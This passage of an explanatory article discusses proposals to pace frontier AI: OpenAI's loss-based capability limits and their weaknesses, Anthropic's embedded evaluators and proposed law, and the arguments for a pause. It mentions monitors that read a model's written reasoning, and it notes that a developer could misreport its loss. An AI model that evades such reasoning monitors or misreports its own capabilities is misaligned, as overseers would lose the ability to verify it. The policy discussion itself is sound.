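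OpenAI published losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics at losses below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be.

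That uncertainty is a reason to want such a limit. Developers can test only for dangers they have thought of, but they can measure loss without knowing what the model will be able to do. They can also measure it during pretraining, before teaching the model to use tools. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to decide where to set the limit. Nobody could have worked out from GPT-4's score that the mathematical breakthroughs would come at 0.76.

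Perplexity also misses much of what makes models capable. Pachocki acknowledged, according to Mint's *Explained*, that it leaves out advances made after pretraining, such as teaching models to reason step by step. Mowshowitz (2026), who also writes as thezvi, notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also give a developer near the limit a reason to put more effort into later stages of training, where the score does not change.

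Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose Heron and a rival model predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If Heron's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the rival's splits it into 200, Heron's loss per token is 0.8 and the rival's is 1.0. A rule to stop when loss per token falls below 0.9 would stop Heron but let the rival continue. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data. As models approach the unknown point where the text cannot be predicted any better, small improvements in the score may correspond to large gains in ability.

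On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss an excellent research tool but said a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. Even so, OpenAI's disclosure had prompted a competitor to publish information that labs rarely share.

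The proposal's biggest gap is enforcement. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, but he did not say how anyone would measure success or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). OpenAI's scores also come from its own internal code. Outsiders cannot check them, so a company could agree to the limit, cross it, and falsely report a higher loss.

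### Amodei's proposals

Amodei relies more on inspectors and law. In September, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. He considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, and six METR researchers have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

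On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make such evaluators compulsory. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law would also require developers to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

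The waiting period avoids one measurement problem, because anyone with access can count days. But someone has to decide which models it covers and what counts as building a successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts work on safety, security and alignment. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a fault in training software could help both a safety experiment and the next model. As Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt. Fourteen days is also only half the time the EU's Code of Practice treats as adequate for most outside testing.

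The safety thresholds would be harder to measure. Anthropic prefers testing what models can do to relying on loss, but at the end of November Mowshowitz complained that it had not named a specific alternative. Anthropic itself has had difficulty with the biology and research tests that its models now pass, which shows how hard it would be to write thresholds based on such tests into law.

A law would solve the problem of rivals that do not wait, at least within one country. It would also help because competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. A bill has better prospects in the new Congress, where the Democrats have a majority, but President Trump could veto it.

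Some critics think even a strict American law would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the two countries would probably need an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

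An American slowdown might shrink the lead less than he fears. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back for longer, Chinese developers would wait longer to learn from them. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, though ChinaTalk thinks the United States would probably keep some of it. That might leave enough time for a domestic law, but not the many years that Lifland thinks developers need.
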